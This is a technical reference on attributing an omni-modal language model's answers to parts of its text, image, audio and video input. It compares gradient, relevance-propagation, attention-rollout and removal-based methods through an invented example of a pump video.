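# Attributing a model's output across text, image, audio and video tokens

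## What is attribution, and how do text, images, sound and video share one sequence?

Attribution scores each part of a model's input by how much a given output depended on it. If a language model answers a question about a long contract, two clauses on page seven might get the highest scores. An omni-modal model takes text, images, audio and video in one sequence, so the highest scores may go to a paragraph, a photograph, four seconds of speech, or a mixture of these. The main example here is Qwen2.5-Omni, an openly available model from 2025, because Alibaba, which made it, documented how it handles each kind of input, or modality.

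One invented case runs through the whole reference. A 40-second video with its soundtrack shows a technician at a pump. Between seconds 12 and 15 she opens the inlet valve. From second 22 the soundtrack carries a rattle, and the needle of a pressure gauge in the corner of the picture starts to tremble. A passage from the pump's manual comes with the video: a rattle after the inlet valve opens usually means air in the line, and the operator should stop the pump and bleed the line. The question asks what went wrong and what the technician should do. The model answers in three sentences:

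1. The technician opened the inlet valve.
2. A few seconds later the pump began to rattle.
3. This points to air in the line, so she should stop the pump and bleed it before restarting.

To attribute this answer, we have to choose a target and divide the input into source units before scoring. The target is the output whose cause we want to find, which can be a single token, a sentence or the whole response. A source unit is a set of input positions that receives one score. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a method for omni-modal models, treats a text passage or an image as one unit and cuts audio and video into units of about a second. It excludes the question, the system prompt and formatting tokens from the candidate sources. With this division, the pump example has 81 units: 40 seconds of video, 40 seconds of audio and the text passage.

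### Used, stated, justified

"Where did sentence 2 come from?" can be a question about the model's computation, namely whether the model would still have written the sentence without the rattle. An experimenter can test this by silencing the soundtrack from second 22 and checking whether the sentence becomes less probable. An attribution that matches the results of such interventions is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used.

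Asking the model to cite its own sources, called self-citation, takes much less compute. A prompt can request a time span or a passage number after each sentence. But the model generates the citation as text too, and nothing in that process ensures that the cited span is the one that affected the sentence.

Whether a source would justify the claim is a different matter again, and the model's computation has no bearing on it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the word corroborative for attributions of this sort, and observes that they would stay valid if some other model had produced the same output. (The paper's contrasting term, contributive, concerns sources in the training data, which is a separate subject from the input.)

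In the pump example, the answers can easily differ. A model trained on plenty of text about pumps could write sentence 3 without the manual. The manual passage would still justify the advice, and the model might well cite it, but removing it would barely change the output. For sentence 2, a person would probably mark the rattle as the evidence, while the model may have relied on the trembling needle. In that case, attributing the sentence to the needle would be faithful to the model but disagree with the person.

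Researchers therefore measure faithfulness separately from agreement with human evidence, which is how well an attribution matches the parts people marked. A high score on one test is weak evidence about the other. Yan and colleagues ran both tests on questions about documents, comparing their own attention-based method with leave-one-out, which hides each unit in turn and measures how much this harms the response. The passages and images that leave-one-out picked out had a slightly larger effect on Qwen2.5-Omni's responses. But leave-one-out agreed less with the human marks, ranking a marked unit above an unmarked one with probability 0.72, compared with 0.83 for the attention-based method.

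### From files to one row of vectors

Qwen2.5-Omni is a decoder-only model with encoders attached. The decoder reads a sequence of vectors from left to right and extends it one token at a time. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes how the encoders turn images and sound into vectors that can go in the same sequence.

Text takes the fewest steps to enter the sequence. A tokenizer splits it into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 151,643, and the model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each piece. Text tokens are discrete, and the same word piece always starts from the same vector.

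For sound, the software resamples the waveform to 16 kHz and computes a spectrogram, a table of the energy in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder condenses the table into one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds, or 25 a second. For an image, the vision encoder computes a feature vector for each patch of 14 × 14 pixels. A small network, the projector, then merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one vector of the width the language model expects, so one image token covers 28 × 28 pixels. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the vector width as 3,584 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, the sister model that supplied the vision encoder. The audio and image vectors are continuous tokens, meaning that no step rounds them to a vocabulary entry. They enter the language model's context like any other token's embedding, as *A failure of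 Imagination* (2026) describes for Qwen2.5-VL.

Video is a series of frames, two per second by default, and the vision encoder packs each pair of consecutive frames into one grid of tokens. If the video has sound, Qwen2.5-Omni cuts the picture and audio streams into two-second chunks and, within each chunk, places all the picture tokens before all the audio tokens. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026), a paper on shortening such token sequences, writes this layout as V₁, A₁, V₂, A₂ and so on. Each token also has position numbers for time, height and width. The time number advances by one every 40 milliseconds in both streams, so a sound and a picture from the same moment have matching time numbers even when hundreds of tokens separate them.

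Suppose the pump video measures 640 × 360 pixels. With its sides rounded to multiples of 28 pixels, each frame is 23 squares wide and 13 high. Each pair of frames therefore takes 299 tokens, the count that *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) reports for Qwen2.5. Forty seconds of video take 11,960 picture tokens and 1,000 audio tokens, split into 20 chunks of 598 picture tokens and 50 audio tokens each. The manual passage behind sentence 3 might take 60 tokens and the question 15, so the passage would fill less than half a percent of the sequence.

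Resolution changes these numbers a great deal. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EchoingPixels*, cap the frame size and count at most 144 picture tokens a second, or 169 with the sound. *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025) gives a larger example, in which eight frames of 704 × 1088 pixels become 3,900 tokens, or 975 per pair of frames. At that size, twenty seconds with sound would reach 20,000 tokens, about the same as the figure Ding, Ji and colleagues (2026) give in *OmniSIFT* for a typical clip of that length. Rates also differ between models. MiniCPM-o 4.5, which Yan and colleagues also tested, takes one frame a second and uses 64 tokens for each.

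The layout also varies. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that uses audio tokens of about 80 milliseconds and drops the fixed two-second chunks, aligning the streams by their time numbers alone. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes its successor, which inserts explicit timestamps among the audio and video tokens. *OmniReasoner* (2026) uses the two-second layout but starts every chunk with a plain-text marker giving the time in seconds. Such a marker is a discrete token in the middle of a recording, so whoever defines the source units has to decide whether it belongs to the second it labels or to no unit.

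### How the answer comes out

The decoder is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. Attention is the operation by which one position draws on others. For position t, a head computes a weight Aₜ(i) for every position i up to and including t. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum

Σᵢ Aₜ(i) · vᵢ

where vᵢ is a vector computed from position i. The layer combines the outputs of its heads, transforms the result and passes it to the next layer. Qwen2.5-Omni's 7-billion-parameter version has 28 layers of 28 heads, so every generated token comes with 784 separate distributions of attention over the row.

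A position can draw only on itself and on positions to its left, so the order of the sequence matters. Within a chunk, the audio tokens can draw on the picture tokens, but not the reverse. Gong and colleagues consider this a handicap for any method that evaluates tokens early, because a later sound can make an earlier frame important. The picture tokens from second 12, where the technician opens the valve, contain no information about the rattle at second 22. Only positions further right can combine the two.

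After the last layer, the vector at the final position is used to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. (A separate component turns the answer into speech, as a later section explains.) Because the generated tokens are now part of the sequence, the model can write sentence 3 by attending to its own sentence 2 and hardly at all to the soundtrack.

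To measure how strongly the input supports a given response, one feeds the finished response y = y₁ … y_T back in with the input x and takes the average log-probability of its tokens:

ℓ(y | x) = (1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, ℓ is measured in nats. The drop is the decrease in ℓ when units are hidden. A drop of 0.1 nats per token means that the response's tokens are about 10 percent less probable on average.

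### How the token types differ

| | Text | Image | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | vocabulary entry | continuous vector | continuous vector | continuous vector |
| One token covers | a word or part of one | 28 × 28 pixels | about 40 ms | 28 × 28 pixels of two frames |
| Typical count | a few dozen per passage | 299 at 640 × 360 | 25 per second | 299 per second at 640 × 360 |
| Neighbours | mostly different content | often the same surface | often the same sound | often near-copies a second later |
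| Order | reading order | height and width | time | time, height and width |
| Alone | often a readable word | a scrap of colour or texture | a fragment of a syllable | a blend of two scraps |

*Token types in Qwen2.5-Omni. The counts at 640 × 360 are for the pump example.*

Unlike text embeddings, continuous tokens already contain information from their surroundings when they enter the decoder. Qwen2.5-Omni's audio encoder lets the slices within each two-second block attend to one another, so a token that nominally stands for 40 milliseconds may hold information from anywhere in its block. Most layers in Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder limit attention to windows of 112 × 112 pixels, but four layers attend across the whole image. A token from the corner with the gauge could therefore hold information about the technician's hand.

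With video there is also a hard limit on resolution in time. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames*, inspected the weights that merge two frames, xₐ and x_b, into one grid. Any such merge splits into a part that depends on the sum of the frames and a part that depends on their difference:

U(xₐ, x_b) = ½ W_Σ ∗ (xₐ + x_b) + ½ W_Δ ∗ (xₐ − x_b)

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the norm of the difference weights W_Δ is 0.005 times that of the sum weights W_Σ. Each video token therefore encodes little more than the sum of its two frames, and swapping the frames would barely change the token. At two frames a second, each token covers one second of video, so attribution scores on these tokens can't show which half of that second mattered.

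Redundancy is harder to determine because it depends on the footage and the task. Zhao and colleagues measured how the similarity between two frames of the same video changes as the time between them grows. In long videos, the median similarity fell from 0.28 at one second to 0.09 at three, which is within the range for frames from unrelated videos. In short clips, it fell more slowly and was still 0.14 at eight seconds. A steady 40-second shot of a pump is likely to resemble the short clips, with each second's images repeating much of the previous second's.

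Ding and colleagues randomly removed three quarters of the audio and video tokens from the input to a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Its accuracy on Video-MME, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, fell only from 67.6 to 66.1 percent. Few paragraphs would remain as understandable after losing three quarters of their words at random. Captions got worse by more, with the total error rate rising from 48.1 to 56.9 percent, presumably because a description needs details that a multiple-choice answer doesn't. For attribution, this means that a video token can carry the evidence the model needs and still be dispensable, because neighboring tokens carry the same evidence.

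### One width, no common scale

All these vectors have the same number of entries, so the same attention heads can process them. But a score of 0.02 on a word does not necessarily mean the same thing as 0.02 on a patch of video. Equal width does not ensure that a word, a syllable fragment and a blurred square carry equal amounts of content, or that vectors with related meanings are near each other.

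The way developers train these models supports this. In the first training stage of Qwen2.5-Omni, the Qwen Team kept the language model fixed and trained the audio and vision encoders separately. Each encoder learns to produce vectors the language model can use, but nothing requires the vectors for the sound of a rattle and the sight of a shaking needle to be close together. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVinci*, an omni-modal model from NVIDIA, added a module to bring such vectors closer. It condenses a video's picture stream and sound stream into one vector each, and training pulls these two vectors together while pushing vectors from different videos apart. They report better performance with the module, which would have little to add if projection to a common width already aligned the streams. However, the module aligns only summaries of whole streams, not individual tokens.

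Inside the decoder, the labels "audio token" and "video token" become even less reliable. In *Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) selected clips where one modality determined the correct answer and the other, taken alone, misled the model. They blanked the decisive modality before its encoder, which made the model answer incorrectly. Then they restored internal states from the intact run, but only at the other modality's positions. Restoring video positions partly recovered answers that had depended on sound, and restoring audio positions partly recovered answers that had depended on the picture. The effect was concentrated in sink tokens, which are positions that attract unusually heavy attention, and it appeared in all five models they tested, including Qwen2.5-Omni.

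The layers in between had carried information about sound to the video positions and information about pictures to the audio positions. In the pump example, a high score on the audio positions of second 23 might therefore reflect the rattle or the needle trembling in the picture tokens just before them.

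## What do established attribution methods take for granted?

Most attribution methods are older than omni-modal models. Researchers developed them for classifiers, which take one image or one sentence and score each label on a fixed list. This setting makes attribution easier. All of the input is of one kind, so nobody has to compare a word with a sound. There is only one label's score to explain, and the input comes in separate pieces, such as words, that an experimenter can delete.

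The pump example meets none of these assumptions. Its input mixes pictures, sound and text, its output is three sentences long, and its soundtrack has no natural boundaries. These differences pose separate problems, though people often treat them as one. A method can handle mixed input well and long answers badly, or the other way round.

### Gradients

Let F(x) be the score to explain, for instance the logit of the word "rattle", which is its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The gradient of F at token i describes how F responds to tiny changes in the token's vector xᵢ. Gradient times input, the simplest method of this family, multiplies the two and adds up over the vector's entries d:

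sᵢ = Σ_d xᵢ,d · ∂F/∂xᵢ,d

The result estimates how far F would fall if xᵢ shrank to the zero vector. In an image classifier, zero can represent a black pixel, but a zero vector in the input row of Qwen2.5-Omni doesn't represent any particular input. Encoders turn even silence and black frames into vectors with non-zero entries.

Because the zero point is arbitrary, scores from different encoders can't be reliably compared. Suppose an engineer adds the same constant vector c to every audio vector and changes the decoder so that it subtracts c again. The model's answers and gradients stay the same, but the score of each audio token changes by c · ∂F/∂xᵢ. This could reverse the ranking of the rattle and the manual passage.

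Integrated gradients replaces the implicit zero with an explicit baseline x′ and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = Σ_d (xᵢ,d − x′ᵢ,d) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,d dα

The scores of all tokens add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they are only as meaningful as the baseline x′. Black frames and silence are plausible baselines for video and sound, but text has no agreed equivalent. Even black frames can hide pixels that matter when the method runs on pixels. If the needle of the pressure gauge is black on a white dial, the factor x − x′ is zero for every needle pixel, so these pixels score zero however heavily the model relied on them.

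The straight-line path from the baseline to the input also causes trouble for text. A point halfway between the embedding of "valve" and the embedding of a padding token is not a word, and the model wasn't trained on anything like it. This is less of a problem for video and audio, since a dimmed frame is still a picture and a quiet recording is still a sound.

Even with a good baseline, token scores still have to be combined into scores for source units. One second of the pump video has about twelve times as many tokens as one second of its soundtrack, so summing absolute values adds more noise to the video's score. Averaging avoids this but dilutes the scores of the few tokens that show the gauge. The noise is substantial in deep networks. In *GLIMPSE*, a method for models that answer questions about an image, Shen (2025) notes that raw gradients fluctuate strongly across layers and produce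 speckled heat maps.

Grad-CAM smooths some of this out by averaging. It comes from convolutional image classifiers, whose last layers hold a stack of feature maps A¹, A² and so on, each a coarse grid over the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient over the Z cells of the grid, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

w_k = (1/Z) Σ_u,v ∂F/∂Aᵏ(u,v)

map(u,v) = max(0, Σ_k w_k · Aᵏ(u,v))

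This needs a single grid on which every part of the input has a place. The picture tokens for each second of the pump video fit on a 23 × 13 grid, but there are 40 such grids, and words and sounds have no height or width. Applying the formula to the picture tokens alone may produce a usable heat map, but that map cannot show the rattle. One way to avoid needing the grid is to treat the attention heads of the last layer as if they were the feature maps. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, did this for models that take text and images, but only as a baseline for their own method.

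### Relevance and attention across layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and hands it back through the network until it reaches the input. As *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) recounts, Bach and colleagues designed it in 2015 to find the contributions of single pixels to an image classifier's prediction. Its central principle is conservation, which means that the relevance in each layer adds up to the same total:

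Σᵢ Rᵢ (layer l) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (layer l + 1) = F(x)

In a layer that computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ, a common rule divides the relevance of unit j in proportion to what each input contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ

The small number ε, which takes the sign of zⱼ, keeps the denominator away from zero. If an internal unit has relevance 2 and receives 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get relevance of about 1.5 and 0.5.

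Other kinds of layer need their own rules, and for a long time some transformer layers had none. Early versions applied LRP only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward blocks between them, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) added rules for the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, and for multiplying those weights by the values. Programmers can implement LRP as gradient times input with a modified gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form, which needs only one backward pass per prediction. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) propagates relevance over the graph of operations that deep-learning software already records, aiming to make LRP independent of the model's architecture.

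On a mixed sequence, the user must decide where to stop propagating relevance. If propagation stops at the decoder's input, relevance is assigned to vectors that already blend information from their surroundings, which in Qwen2.5-Omni's audio encoder are two-second blocks. If it continues into the encoders, it needs rules for their layers and ends at pixels for the video, frequency bands for the sound and word pieces for the text. Conservation helps because it makes all the scores shares of the same F(x). But it doesn't make the division between picture and sound correct, since a different set of rules can conserve the same total and divide it differently.

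Attention rollout works in the forward direction and uses no gradients. Abnar and Zuidema proposed it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Each layer of a transformer adds its result to what was already there, so rollout mixes the layer's average attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which stands for the part that a position keeps of itself. It then multiplies the matrices of all L layers. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes the step as

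Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

Each entry of R sums over every path by which one token's content could have reached another, weighting each path by the product of the attention along it. In Abnar and Zuidema's tests, these scores correlated better than raw attention with the effect of blanking out words. But *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that the tests compared the scores only with raw attention, and that none of them judged relevance independently of the model under study.

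Rollout's formula treats all attention as support, so evidence against an answer counts the same as evidence for it. The formula also doesn't include a target, so if the model considered "rattle" and "hum" at the same position, rollout would give the same scores for both.

A third weakness appears only in decoders, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. If an idealised decoder spreads this attention evenly, the average position attended to from position t is (t + 1)/2, and mixing in the identity moves this average to 0.75t + 0.25. After 28 layers, only 0.75²⁸ of the original distance from the start remains, or about 0.0003. The pump example has roughly 13,000 input tokens, so rollout would put the average source of the answer near position 5, before nearly all of the video. In a text encoder such as BERT, where attention runs both ways, the same even spread would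 put the average near the middle of the text.

Real attention is far from even, and rollout does better in tests than this calculation might suggest. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared rollout with AttnLRP on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text. In one test, they removed the highest-ranked tokens step by step and tracked how quickly the model's own response became less likely. In the other, they restored the tokens. When they ranked image and text tokens together, AttnLRP beat rollout on both tests in all six benchmarks. When they ranked image patches alone, rollout beat AttnLRP on the restoring test in three of the six.

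In these results, AttnLRP seems worth its complexity compared with rollout on images and text, although Shen doubts that LRP methods are. Yuan and colleagues' own method, VTRACE, scored higher than both. A later section explains how VTRACE puts image and text scores on one scale.

### Deletable parts

LIME and its relatives ignore the inside of the model. They hide random subsets of the input, record F each time and fit a linear model to the results:

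F(z) ≈ w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ

Here zⱼ is 1 if part j stays and 0 if it is hidden, and the fitted weight wⱼ is the part's score. Runs that stay close to the original input count for more in the fit. The method works with any model and any number as F, including the log-probability of a whole sentence. It gives every part a score in the same unit, whether the part is a word or a photograph. ContextCite, which the next section covers, applies the idea to passages in a language model's prompt.

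LIME needs an input that divides into parts. Text divides into words, and for images, experimenters usually cut the picture into patches of similar colour and grey some of them out. The soundtrack of the pump video has no such parts. If an experimenter cuts out second 22, the rest of the sound plays a second early and no longer matches the picture, so the probability of sentence 2 might fall because of the mismatch rather than the missing rattle.

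Whether a recording has discrete parts depends partly on whether someone has divided it. In the first version of *OmniTrace*, from spring 2026, Yan and colleagues said that a simple baseline, which compares the embedding of a generated sentence with the embedding of each source, could not be applied to audio or video. They argued that a stretch of time is not a self-contained unit in the way a passage is. In a later version, they divided the recordings into one-second units and ran the same kind of baseline on both audio and video, but it performed poorly. On audio, its lift, meaning the extra harm from hiding its top units compared with random ones, was 0.034 nats per token, less than half of the 0.077 for their own method.

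### Sentence 2 as a test case

The table applies the methods to the second sentence of the pump answer, "A few seconds later the pump began to rattle."

| Method | Pictures, sound and text together | A whole sentence as the target | Removable parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | depends on an arbitrary zero point | possible | not needed |
| Integrated gradients | needs a baseline for each modality | possible | only for the baseline |
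| Grad-CAM | leaves out sound and text | possible | not needed |
| LRP, AttnLRP | needs rules for every encoder it enters | possible, at a cost | not needed |
| Rollout | runs, but drifts to early positions | ignores the target | not needed |
| LIME | one unit of measurement for all | possible | needed |

*How the classic methods fare with sentence 2.*

LIME can compare the rattle with the manual passage if someone first finds a clean way to silence one second of sound. Gradient times input needs no silencing, and it can take the sentence's total log-probability as F. But it can't be used to determine whether the rattle or the manual mattered more, because that comparison depends on the zero point.

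The method of Chefer and colleagues handles mixed input and needs no removal, but it runs into difficulty with the target. For each layer, it multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, drops the negative products and averages over the heads:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. A relevance matrix R starts as the identity and collects each layer's contribution:

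R ← R + Ā · R

Some of the models they studied keep text and images in separate streams and need four such matrices: text to text, image to image, text to image, and image to text. Models that join both in one sequence need only the single rule above. The user then reads the row of R for the token on which the model bases its classification. That row contains a score for every word and image patch.

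Qwen2.5-Omni also works on one sequence, so this rule would not have to change for sound. However, ∇A is the gradient of one class score, and sentence 2 has about ten tokens. The gradient of their summed log-probability is the sum of their gradients, but the resulting map can differ from the sum of their separate maps because the rule drops negative products. If attention to second 22 raises the score of "rattle" by 0.3 and lowers that of "later" by 0.3, the two cancel in the sum and second 22 gets no attribution. Computing a separate map for each token would keep the 0.3 for "rattle".

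Shen's GLIMPSE produces separate maps for the image and the prompt. It places image, prompt and response in one sequence, runs one backward pass for each generated token, and combines the resulting maps into a weighted average for the whole response. For the image map, a token's weight grows with the model's confidence in it and its relevance to the prompt. For the prompt map, the weight grows with confidence and relevance to the image. The result depends on this choice of weights, but some weighting of this kind is hard to avoid. Chen, Guo and colleagues warn in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) that a gradient map can mislead when it includes tokens that the model could have predicted from language patterns alone.

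On a set of human attention maps for questions about images, Shen reports that GLIMPSE achieved a rank correlation 46 percent higher than that of the best earlier method. This measures agreement with where people look, not faithfulness to the model. GLIMPSE also keeps the image map and the prompt map separate, so it never has to rank a patch against a word. Its weights depend on there being exactly two modalities, each used to check the other. If a soundtrack were added, someone would have to decide whether to check the rattle against the picture, the manual or the question.

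### Do existing tools assume one modality?

In the first version of *OmniTrace*, Yan and colleagues claimed that existing attribution methods assume a single modality and a fixed target. The claim about modality had been out of date for images and text for about five years, since Chefer and colleagues published a method for both in 2021. They stated that their method could extend to more than two modalities. *LVLM-Interpret* (2024), an interactive tool by Stan and colleagues, relates a vision-language model's answers to the input image through raw attention, relevance maps and causal analysis. GLIMPSE (2025) also covers images and text, and it doesn't assume a fixed target because it explains free-form answers.

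The part about fixed targets is slightly better supported. Yan and colleagues left LRP and rollout out of their comparison partly because many such methods come from classification, while generation calls for a new attribution at every step. They added that some of the methods need attention between all pairs of tokens, or repeated passes over the sequence. These objections concern where the methods came from and how much computation they need. An experimenter can still let the model finish, feed the response back in and attribute it afterwards, which is how Yuan and colleagues tested both rollout and AttnLRP on long answers with written-out reasoning.

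The criticism is much better supported for sound and video. Chefer and colleagues tested their method on text with images and on object detection, and mentioned further modalities without testing them. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey that covers interpretability for video models, describes the method as suitable for any transformer, but its example of a two-modality input is also text and image. Yuan and colleagues tested single images and list multi-image and long-context inputs as future work.

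The later version of *OmniTrace* makes a narrower claim. It compares seven earlier ways of attributing generated text. Four cover images, but only one, asking the model to cite its own sources, covers audio and video. Yan and colleagues had an interest in this result because they developed a competing method, and their comparison leaves out GLIMPSE, LVLM-Interpret and the method of Chefer and colleagues. Including these would only add to the methods that cover images. The charge is therefore wrong about images and text but largely right about recordings, since before 2026 hardly anyone had attributed individual sentences of a generated answer to moments in audio or video.

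### Memory

Memory is probably part of the reason. When a model is only generating text, the software can discard most of a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. A backward pass uses those results again, for every layer and every token, so the software has to store or recompute them. Even without its sound, the pump video has 40 times as many tokens as a single image of the same size.

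Yan and colleagues ran into this limit in their first version. They tried attention weighted by gradients as one signal and reported results for it on images and short audio questions. They left it out for audio summaries and video questions because it needed too much memory.

In Yuan and colleagues' tests on images and text, AttnLRP used 87 GB of a graphics card's 96 GB at around 3,000 tokens, while VTRACE, which reads stored states from a forward pass, used 31 GB. AttnLRP also needs a backward pass for each token it explains, so long answers take longer to explain. At the resolution of the pump example, 3,000 tokens would cover about nine seconds of video with sound. For all 40 seconds, AttnLRP would need more than 300 GB even if its memory use grew only in proportion to length.

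Memory use grows faster for methods that need attention between all pairs of tokens. With 13,000 tokens and 784 heads, the full attention matrices of Qwen2.5-Omni would fill about 265 GB at two bytes per weight, not counting gradients. The rows for the 40 or so answer tokens would fill less than 1 GB. Processing one layer at a time and recomputing discarded values can reduce the memory needed for the full matrices, but it slows the calculation.

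Methods that avoid gradients can also be slow. Chen and colleagues developed EAGLE, which divides an image into regions and finds the ones that matter by running the model on different selections. In their tests on captions by the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, EAGLE used 18 GB of memory, while two gradient-based methods, LLaVA-CAM and iGOS++, used 47 and 97 GB. EAGLE's rankings were also more faithful, but it took 436 seconds, compared with 22 for LLaVA-CAM and 63 for iGOS++. Its search requires (n² + n)/2 runs of the model for n regions. The 81 source units of the pump example would require 3,321 runs, each over about 13,000 tokens.

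## How can part of an image, a recording or a video be removed to measure its effect?

The simplest way to remove a text passage is to delete it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) traces a language model's statements to sentences in its prompt, and removes a sentence by dropping its tokens. The rest of the prompt usually still reads as text, but the cut can change the meaning of a neighbouring sentence. In one of the paper's examples, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

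Deleting a second of sound does more damage. Cutting second 22 from the pump's soundtrack would lower every later sound's time number by 25, which would cause the mismatch between sound and picture described in the previous section. The audio encoder would also group the remaining seconds into different two-second blocks, so the same sounds would produce different vectors.

An experimenter could instead remove the 25 vectors for second 22 after the encoder has produced them, and leave the later vectors' time numbers unchanged. But the slices within a block attend to one another, so the vectors for second 23 may still contain information from second 22.

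### The replay test

The October 2026 version of *OmniTrace* avoids both problems by keeping the sequence intact and emptying part of it. Yan and colleagues replace a unit with a placeholder, which is content-free input of the same length. For video they use black frames, for audio silence at the recording's own noise floor, for an image a black image of the same size, and for text the same number of blank tokens. The test has five steps:

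1. Let the model answer the question, and keep its response y.
2. Feed y back with the intact input x and compute its average log-probability, ℓ(y | x).
3. Put placeholders in the place of a chosen set of units H, before the encoder processes them.
4. Score the same response again. The difference is the drop, Δ(H) = ℓ(y | x) − ℓ(y | x without H).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same number of units chosen at random.

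All other units keep their positions and timestamps. Yan and colleagues checked on video that only the hidden unit's tokens change. In Qwen2.5-Omni's audio, silencing one second should also change the tokens of the other second in its block. This removes traces of the hidden sound but makes the drop slightly less specific to that second.

Keeping the response fixed makes the scores comparable, since the model might otherwise write a different answer for every altered input. But when the experimenter silences the rattle and rescores sentence 3, sentence 2 still mentions a rattle. The test therefore misses any influence the sound has on sentence 3 through sentence 2. A later section discusses this indirect influence.

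The model always picked its most probable token, so a replay should rank the same tokens first. For Qwen2.5-Omni, this happened at only 81 to 88 percent of positions. Yan and colleagues attribute the mismatch to rounding in the half-precision arithmetic used during generation. Each drop is the difference between two replays of the same tokens, so the mismatch is present in both.

The random units in step 5 matter because hiding anything tends to do some harm. On audio questions, silencing a random fifth of the recording cost Qwen2.5-Omni 0.075 nats per token, and silencing a random half cost 0.149. Lift subtracts this harm from the drop for a method's top-ranked units:

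lift = Δ(top units) − mean Δ(random units)

Keep gain reverses the test. It hides everything except the selected units and compares the result with keeping the same number of random units:

keep gain = mean Δ(all but random units) − Δ(all but top units)

A positive keep gain means that the selected units preserve the response better than random ones do.

Two further measures, sentence lift and sentence specificity, apply to single sentences. Suppose a method picks three seconds of sound for sentence 2 of the pump answer. Hiding them lowers the sentence's log-probability by 0.30 nats per token, while hiding three random seconds lowers it by 0.05, so the sentence lift is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Hiding the three picked seconds also lowers the log-probabilities of sentences 1 and 3 by 0.02 and 0.18 nats per token, or 0.10 on average, so the sentence specificity is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. A sound that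 supports the whole answer could have a high sentence lift but a specificity near zero.

### When the placeholder does the damage

Yan and colleagues also tried replacing all of a unit's embeddings with their mean. This worked badly for text, where hiding one random passage lowered the response's log-probability by 1.70 nats per token regardless of the passage, compared with 0.03 with blank tokens. A drop of 1.70 nats leaves the response's tokens with only about 18 percent of their probability on average. A long run of identical vectors is unlike any text the model has processed, so the drop mostly measures the damage from the replacement rather than the effect of removing the passage.

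The two fills gave similar results on audio and video. With a fifth of the audio recording hidden, the same selected units had a lift of 0.069 with silence and 0.078 with the mean embedding. The corresponding values for video were 0.016 and 0.014. A likely reason is that recordings often contain runs of near-identical vectors, as in a steady hum or a still shot.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) warn in *RISE* that the fill used to replace part of an image can create false evidence. If an experimenter uncovers an oval region on a plain grey canvas, a classifier may label it a balloon. Blurring avoids the sharp edges, but a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Silence and black frames can mislead a model too. If the pump's soundtrack goes silent at second 22, the silence could count as evidence that the pump stopped, and the drop would then include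 the effect of that false clue.

Another option is to scramble the content but keep its overall statistics. AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* for a video agent, a system that retrieves frames with tools before it answers. They randomised the phase of each retrieved frame's Fourier transform, which destroys the shapes but keeps the strength of every spatial frequency. The frames stayed in the same order with the same timestamps.

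Their agent writes a new description of the frames and a new answer on every run, so its answer can change even when the input doesn't. They therefore compared the scrambled runs with runs on intact frames. Across 1,258 questions about long videos, the answer changed in 63.9 percent of the scrambled runs and 34.6 percent of the intact ones, so only the difference of 29.3 points is attributed to the content.

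This measurement is rough for a single question. With three runs per condition, the difference can take only seven values, and for a question with average change rates its standard deviation would be about 0.39, larger than the average effect. The replay test of Yan and colleagues doesn't have this sampling noise because it scores fixed tokens instead of counting changed answers. But it requires the model's token probabilities, while the method of AlHamidi and colleagues requires only the answers and a way to alter the retrieved frames.

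### Leave-one-out and ContextCite

Hiding units can also produce a ranking. Leave-one-out, for example, hides each unit separately and ranks the units by the drop each one causes. If the test then hides only the top unit, no other ranking can beat leave-one-out, because the ranking and the test measure the same drop. Another ranking may do better when the test hides two or more units, because the units that cause the largest drops separately may not cause the largest drop together.

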